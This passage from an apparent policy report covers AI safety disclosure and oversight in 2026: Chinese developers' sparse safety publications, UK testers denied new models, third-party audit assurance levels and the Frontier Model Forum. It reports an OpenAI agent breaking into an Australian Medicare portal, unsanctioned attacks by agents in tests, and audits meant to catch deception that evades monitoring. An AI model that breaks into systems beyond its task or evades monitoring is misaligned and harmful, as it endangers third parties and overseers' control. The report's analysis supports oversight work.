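The same problem affects a much larger count from October 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, reports that only 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model. For 9 of them, or 1.1 percent of the total, the result was available by launch. SemiAnalysis found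 no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The published figures don't explain the remaining 13, which may have come with statements too general to qualify.

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about matters such as harmful outputs, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count statements that a company had trained a model safely or evaluated it. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but that statement does not include a result for any particular model.

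SemiAnalysis also declined to apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. This is defensible, because a smaller or later version can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage for companies that release many versions. A company that tested its main model thoroughly, published all the results and released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10 percent. Arab 48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages as a safety ranking, partly because companies name and count versions differently. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when few models could have helped anyone do serious harm.

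According to The Indian Express, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the finding includes no comparable figures for American companies, so it can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are.

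The companies may still have run tests and kept the results to themselves, or given them to the Chinese government. Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape* that, since 2023, developers have had to file public-facing models with regulators before launch. Chinese rules also require security assessments before release, and a 2025 national standard provides a method for them. The state-backed research institute CAICT has run its own AI safety benchmark since 2024 and gets companies to take part through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

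Chinese regulators may therefore know more than the public, but probably not about every danger. Qian notes that the registry exists to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability. It tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and later versions mostly don't appear. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks. A developer could satisfy the regulators by testing what its model says about politics, without ever testing whether it can help make a biological weapon.

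Z.ai and MiniMax are among the nine companies in the count and also signed the Seoul commitments. If either shared confidential results with the Chinese government, it met the seventh clause, but other governments would have no way of knowing. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU, but not China, supported cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". When companies report only to their home governments, a finding can stay in one country while people in many others use the model.

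### The G7's Hiroshima reports

AI developers can submit accounts of their safety and governance practices through a voluntary reporting framework, part of the Hiroshima AI Process of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that produces policy research, runs the framework. In September 2025 it published a report compiling the developers' answers. The Future of Life Institute describes the report as one of the first comparisons of how companies govern themselves and manage risk.

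This goes further than the Seoul pledge in one respect, because participating companies have somewhere to send their answers. Comparing the answers can also show which practices are common and which companies leave them out, but not whether a company follows the practices it describes. Checking that would require the company's test records or access to its staff.

The framework also covers developers' practices more than their findings. A developer could accurately report that it tests its models for biological misuse, has experts grade the answers and strengthens its filters when necessary, without mentioning that the latest model failed 3 tests in 50. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for submitting a report, but it can't verify their claims, so the credit doesn't reflect accuracy.

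### An international agency to check the reports

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that could fill some of these gaps. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The new agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help countries share its benefits.

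The agency would develop in five phases. Government institutes would first evaluate new models, then build a network to share data and test models together. Governments would agree on common safeguards at the AI summits, and the agency would begin to monitor whether companies follow them. Finally, it would try out audits and inspections of data centres.

Under Belfield's proposal, the agency would first check whether companies had published the documents they promised. This is the simplest check, and METR already does it for the Seoul frameworks. The agency would then compare each company's documents with its competitors' documents, national rules and the findings of independent testers. For instance, if a company promised a certain level of security for a dangerous model, the agency would check whether that security was in place, which the voluntary pledges do not provide for.

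In the later phases, Belfield wants to detect secret or unsafe training runs. Such runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, so he proposes monitoring computing remotely and inspecting the chips for tampering. These measures could reveal that a company had trained a large model without telling anyone, but not what it learned when it tested the model. During the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, a chip monitor at OpenAI might have shown only that the company's computers were busy.

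Belfield answers three objections to the comparison with nuclear power. One is that governments disagree about the danger. He replies that the main powers already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security and that testing will provide better evidence. Much more evidence was available by 2026, but California and the EU responded with their own investigations and rules, which suggests that agreement about a danger is not enough to create an agency. Another objection is that inspectors can't monitor something as intangible as software. Belfield replies that training depends on large, visible data centres. This is convincing for training runs but does not help with test results, which fit in a single file.

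Belfield disagrees with critics who consider the International Atomic Energy Agency a failure, noting that 178 of the 193 United Nations members belong to it. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its powers expanded over decades. This history supports starting small, but AI developers release new models every few months, so there may not be decades to expand an AI agreement.

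The main incentive Belfield proposes for countries to take part is access to advanced chips. Under a separate agreement, countries without an approved system of AI regulation could not import them. This threat would be weakest against the United States, which already controls exports of the most advanced chips. The agency would therefore have the least influence over the country whose companies include most of the leading developers and hold most of the findings. Belfield also accepts that his plans would lose much of their appeal if companies could train frontier models with less computing power or spread the training across many sites.

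Robert Trager and colleagues propose an alternative, discussed by Belfield, that may suit confidential findings better. Their international organisation would certify countries rather than inspect companies, somewhat as international bodies do for aviation and shipping. It could check, without seeing any safety reports itself, that each government has an office that receives them, reads them and asks questions. Neither American nor Chinese companies would have to send trade secrets to a body staffed partly by the other country's officials. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but according to AI Safety in China, President Xi Jinping described its purpose as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which is quite different from checking safety reports.

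Governments could take a first step without founding an agency. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which could follow up on companies' commitments between meetings. The secretariat could ask each company's home government whether it had received confidential safety details from the company, and for which models. It could then publish the answers and dates, but not the details themselves. The public would still not learn of a result such as 3 failures in 50 tests, but it would know whether any government had received a report on the model.

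## Disclosure across borders: British testers and the Australian government

Under the Seoul pledge, most leading developers would share confidential safety details with the US government. Other governments therefore depend on what American companies volunteer and what the US government allows. In September 2026, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers. The same month, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website twelve weeks earlier.

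### What government testers receive

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both test American models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the US body in August 2024. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements gave the US body access to new models before and after release, and that it would advise the companies on making them safer.

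CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The article describes these five companies as all the major American labs, but that leaves out Meta.

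Government testers can get more access than paying customers do. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions show what a model can do when it does not refuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given American and British researchers access to models, training data and the classifiers that catch dangerous requests and answers. AISI says it also received non-public tools and details of the companies' safeguards.

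A tester with this access can check the developer's results rather than trust them. In the hypothetical example of 3 dangerous answers to 50 biology requests, AISI could send the model its own requests and count the dangerous answers. California's disaster agency cannot do this with the summaries it receives. But access to the model does not show a tester what the developer's agents have already done on the internet, so the tester would also need the company's incident records.

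According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government says AISI has tested over 30 models and that its findings have led companies to change models before release. AISI also says its work includes informing allied governments about emerging risks, so if it cannot test a model, other countries may be less informed too.

The agreements have a weak legal basis. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and Tom's Hardware reports that Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A second institute in another country offers some protection against such disruption, as long as developers can still send it their models.

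### The White House's request

According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that four days later, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release.

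AISI did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

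Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to include the additional models the companies had released on 22 September, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. AISI could presumably still test the public versions, but only after customers had them.

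Mint, citing Politico, reports that the official reason was that the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the official's description only if American agencies had finished with Astra before AISI tested it, or if the policy was newer than the official suggested.

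The security reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help whoever gets it first, and each additional tester creates another place where something can go wrong. AISI has itself published an incident report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" during a routine cyber test. Kelly says in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the incident involved Mythos 5. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

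But Britain has the same reason to want early access. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. If a new model can find flaws that older ones miss, a government that gets it late has less time to repair them. British testing can also help Americans. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, a result that matters as much to Astra's American users as to its British ones.

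The White House could have addressed much of its stated concern by setting a deadline for the American review. Without one, AISI could not know whether it would wait a week or until after release. The reported request concerned models rather than test results, so a company could still have sent AISI a written account of its own findings. It is not publicly known whether either company did.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI's relationships still allowed it to test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", and mentioned Astra. This is a reasonable answer for general abilities, since leading models often improve at similar things. It is less reassuring about safeguards and unwanted behaviour, which depend on how each company trains and monitors its models. Testing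 Astra would not show whether Mythos 5.1's filters had a weakness.

Parliament had also struggled to get information from AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm his committee's request for a meeting. The letter did not mention Mythos, but the committee cannot easily ask the testers which models they have missed if it cannot meet them.

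The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to his lobbying, while Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

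Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models but did not promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Bloomberg report does not mention whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. There has been no public sign of another change since, but Britain has no known guarantee against one.

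### The Medicare portal

Australia's case involved an accident that had already happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system.

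Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The table uses Australian dates. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
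| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 4 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials have heard | 4 |

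The prime minister's office learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for the first 54 days. It found the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government learned of the break-in 29 days after OpenAI did, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

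OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to get back in. The agent also retrieved Medicare statistics that were not public. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on another website's account, lists authentication data among the things the agent retrieved. That would conflict with OpenAI's email, but the claim is third-hand. An Australian government review of the breach was still under way in October. Until it is complete, the account of what the agent took comes largely from OpenAI.

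OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and offered evidence and a briefing. Agency staff first noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI had reported the flaw in JFrog's software in much the same way. But the email to Services Australia also disclosed that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system, which called for a message to someone senior as well.

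### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but he now thought it better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

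Kwon's second view is the better one. OpenAI did not need a complete account to warn Services Australia of a weakness in its portal, although checking the facts can prevent a false alarm and investigators often revise their first account. While OpenAI kept checking, an attacker with worse intentions could have used the same weakness, and the agency did not know it had anything to fix. OpenAI had also moved much faster once it connected itself to the Hugging Face attack.

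Kwon also agreed that the breach at Services Australia "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Unlike Hugging Face, the agency had not noticed an intruder, so OpenAI was probably the only source of the information.

OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It told the inquiry that it knew of no further Australian cases, but it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other cases, in a review going back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

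### Whether OpenAI had to tell Australia sooner

There is no public evidence that any law required OpenAI to notify Australia earlier. In October the Australian government was still considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cybersecurity incidents. The government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age. General data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. In this case, that organisation did not know about the breach, and OpenAI says the agent saw no personal information.

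The government was also examining whether the break-in itself violated Australian law. That is a separate question, because a country can ban unauthorised access to computers without requiring the intruder to report it.

SB 53 would probably not have filled the gap, because nobody was hurt and the law's provision for passing reports to other authorities does not mention foreign governments.

A new Australian duty could use a short deadline, like the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days it took the company to find the incident, so Australia would also need to require some monitoring of agents, or at least regular searches of their records.

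OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Báo Mới reports that Australia is also considering criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations, though it is unclear how Australia would enforce such a law against a company abroad. Criminal liability could make companies more careful but also slower to report, unless the law gave them credit for prompt reports.

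### Three separate causes

In both cases a government learned too little or too late, but the causes were different. The White House's request did not delay Australia's hearing about Medicare, and AISI would still have lacked Mythos 5.1 even if OpenAI had emailed Services Australia in August.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Possible remedy | What the remedy would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home government's restriction | AISI and the new American models | An agreement between governments on access, with a time limit for the first review | Incidents that testers cannot see by examining a model |
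| A company's delay | OpenAI's 29 days of silence about Medicare | A deadline of a few days that accepts incomplete reports | The time before the company discovers the incident |
| No known duty to notify a foreign state | Medicare | A law in the affected country, or a treaty | Orders from the home government not to share |

The last two causes are connected, because a company with no legal deadline can take as long as it likes to check its facts, but they need different remedies. OpenAI could have promised to notify every victim within days, and Kwon says it now notifies affected parties immediately. Only governments can create a duty that also binds companies that have made no such promise.

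The remedies could also conflict. An Australian law might require an American developer to describe what its model did, while an American order barred the developer from sharing technical details about it with foreigners. A treaty could settle which obligation comes first. States did this in part for nuclear accidents when they agreed to notify one another after Chernobyl, but AI has no comparable treaty.

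Some of the delay in the Medicare case came from the Australian government. The notice took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, which is too long for a break-in at a national institution. Any country that wants early notice could start by publishing one address for AI incidents, monitored at all hours by staff who know whom to call. This would cost little and would not require the US government's permission.

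### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September, the day after Politico reported the request about British testers, the United States announced an agreement with China to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The announcement followed a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also established regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next due in November. The American text refers to AI as "SI", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" but is otherwise much the same.

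Neither the US nor the Chinese government had explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which office would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a notification system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, shortly before the summit, amid concern about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. The channel might therefore cover these risks, but they are not agreed terms. There is no public sign that either government has used it.

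Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

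A lower threshold would give earlier warnings, but each message would reveal to a rival some of what American or Chinese agents can do. Trump said after the summit that the United States would not share its AI advances with China. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. They could limit a first message to the affected system, the steps needed to secure it and the time, and leave out how the model was built.

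Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since they can share only what they know. In the United States, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios through the Anadolu agency, notes that the report gave no means of enforcement or penalties. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump created it on 4 October. Even a strict American rule would help Australia only if Washington also agreed to share the reports with allies.

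## Outside auditors and industry bodies

A developer that does not want to publish a finding or send it to a government can let an external auditor read the evidence in confidence and announce a conclusion, or give the details to competitors that have agreed to keep them secret. But an auditor's conclusion is worth little if the auditor depends on the company it checks, and companies that warn only one another may fail to inform other people who need to know.

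### The four AI Assurance Levels

AI companies already use outside testers, usually under private contracts that let the company influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system, in which independent experts use non-public information to check a developer's safety claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit.

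| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of querying one system, with its safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
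| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of several systems, with test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, broken release rules | Problems outside the sampled areas, undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, and to decisions and safety-related messages as they happen | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
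| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the system's designers did not foresee | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching both levels assume that significant investment begins soon. The audit costs are loose estimates, but a large developer could easily afford the lower levels. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for incidents, and two days of that spending would pay for a basic AAL-2 audit.

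In the invented example of 3 dangerous answers to 50 biology requests, an AAL-1 auditor could write its own requests and might find the same weakness, but it would have to trust the company's account of the original 50. A more expensive AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests and read logs from others, so it could discover that a tester had stopped after 10 requests or kept only the best of several runs. The public would get the auditor's conclusion without the prompts that produced the dangerous answers.

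Audits also differ in how much of the company the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly judges one part of a company and readers assume the judgement covers all of it. An auditor could have approved every OpenAI model on sale in June 2026 and still have missed the unreleased prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. At AAL-2, the auditor would also see records of past incidents.

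Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to widen an investigation as they learn more. This freedom would have helped in METR and Redwood Research's review of the attack, which covered only one week.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change, because findings about models quickly become outdated. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

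Outside auditors would need security precautions like those proposed for internal auditors, such as working on the developer's premises. Software can also let a tester run private questions on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried this with the tool PySyft, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. Still, they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss and admit that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

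### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

In most private audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay.

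Other professions question an auditor's independence when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of its fees. That limit would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few large companies. An auditor that worked only for six developers and charged them equally would get about 17 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other clients. A common fund would protect independence better. Every developer would pay into it and an independent body would use it to hire the auditors, so no company could punish an auditor for an unwelcome report.

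Expertise is scarce too. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members hold shares if they disclose them. This compromise is reasonable for a narrow technical task, such as checking how a model handles biology questions, but less reasonable for judging whether the company should have released the model.

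Under their proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Everyone else receives a summary or a redacted version, which should still state the level of assurance, what the auditor did not examine and whether the company refused access. If a company withholds evidence without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

The company may correct factual errors in a draft and fix problems before publication, which gives it a reason to cooperate. However, the public may learn only that the model is now safe, not that it gave dangerous answers a month earlier. The auditor should record the original result in the full report even if the company has fixed the fault, since a regulator could use that result to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

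To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after Enron collapsed. The new body would inspect audits and could take away an auditor's accreditation. It might not have any power over the developer, so an unfavorable audit could damage a company's reputation without delaying a release.

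### The White House accord, state laws and embedded evaluators

In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI business is also known as xAI) promised external audits. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could therefore keep its promise either by commissioning an AAL-2 audit or by hiring the firm that designed its safeguards to audit them.

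Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors. Her criticism is still sound. She gives the example of an auditor who agrees to examine only a few safeguards and then issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control, none of which involves a report to a government. Under the accord, an adverse finding goes to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company addresses it. This is better than leaving the finding with the managers who made the model, provided that the directors are willing to overrule them. If they are not, the accord gives the auditor no official to turn to and does not require anyone to tell regulators or other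 developers about the problem.

By early December, the companies had promised most of this but not yet done it. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each signatory would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories would also adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. A company that hires its auditor on the last day would have a month before that meeting. This might be enough time for an AAL-1 audit of one system but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes several months.

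State laws can make such audits compulsory. Crowell & Moring singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits, whereas California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The Illinois requirement is more secure than a promise under the accord, which a company can abandon. But an audit requirement is useful only if the law also prevents companies from choosing a lenient auditor or a very narrow scope.

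California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses Desai's question about who is qualified. Validation would not by itself make an auditor independent, since a qualified firm can still depend on one client for most of its income. Governor Newsom's separate proposal for licensed verifiers would do more for disclosure, because the verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act also includes independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

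Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to such "embedded" evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match him. An embedded evaluator could see decisions as staff make them, a level of access that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3. For instance, an evaluator who could read OpenAI's security alerts on 27 June might have questioned, that same day, the on-call staff's decision to let the hacking test continue.

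The usefulness of these evaluators will depend on their contracts, and an outside researcher has questioned whether all of OpenAI's existing auditors may talk to its employees. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to see a record or publish a conclusion is less independent than an ordinary auditor with a broad contract, no matter how much time the evaluator spends on site. The companies could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the terms, including who pays, who can end the arrangement and whether the evaluator may contact a regulator.

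### The Frontier Model Forum

Competing developers already have a body for sharing safety information, the Frontier Model Forum. This industry-supported non-profit began work in July 2023. In testimony in June 2026, its director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. All the forum's members had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

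The agreement lets member firms share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data. It also covers threats, including who is trying to steal or manipulate a model and how, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms may see what the others send.

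The three dangerous answers in the invented biology test would clearly qualify. The developer could send the requests that produced them to the other five members, and each could try them on its own models. This would do more good than a public summary and be much less dangerous than publishing the requests. However, SpaceX, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members, so their models could keep the same weakness.

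It is less clear whether members would hear about a mistake by another member's staff. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026, OpenAI could have reported the incident as a worrying case of model autonomy. But none of the three categories expressly covers failures of supervision, such as on-call staff misreading an alert. Other companies could learn as much from that mistake as from a new jailbreak. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists updates only up to 12 May, two weeks before OpenAI's staff noticed the agents online, so it cannot show whether OpenAI told the other members.

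The main evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. The claim that sharing works may be true, but outsiders cannot test it because the update does not give the number of exchanges or an example of a member fixing a model after a warning.

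The most specific report of the Forum's use comes from a business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. According to the post, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models by distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, so the companies had a safety reason to cooperate. They also stood to lose customers to cheaper copies, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether they would share a finding that embarrassed one of them.

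Secrecy probably makes companies more open with one another. A comment in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share sensitive work with other developers that they would not let them publish. The comment also points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Nuclear plant operators made a similar trade-off when they agreed to confidential reviews of one another's plants.

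The Forum could give up some of this secrecy with little harm. It could publish the agreement and, once a year, the number of warnings in each category and how many led a recipient to change a model. Because the Forum has only six members, it should leave out who sent each warning. If companies stopped sharing jailbreaks because of an annual count, their candour would be less valuable than the Forum claims. An external auditor could check what remains confidential by looking at whether a company that received a warning had tested its own models for the same fault.

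Governments are not parties to the agreement, though the Forum plans to build more channels to them. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its internal tests, and argues for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing. Such briefings could reach officials sooner than a formal report, but a company could also brief officials about a rival's weakness or an impressive new capability without disclosing an accident of its own.

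The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This would reduce the most obvious gap, which is that the developer with the weakest filters has the most urgent need for findings about biological weapons and may well be outside the group.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

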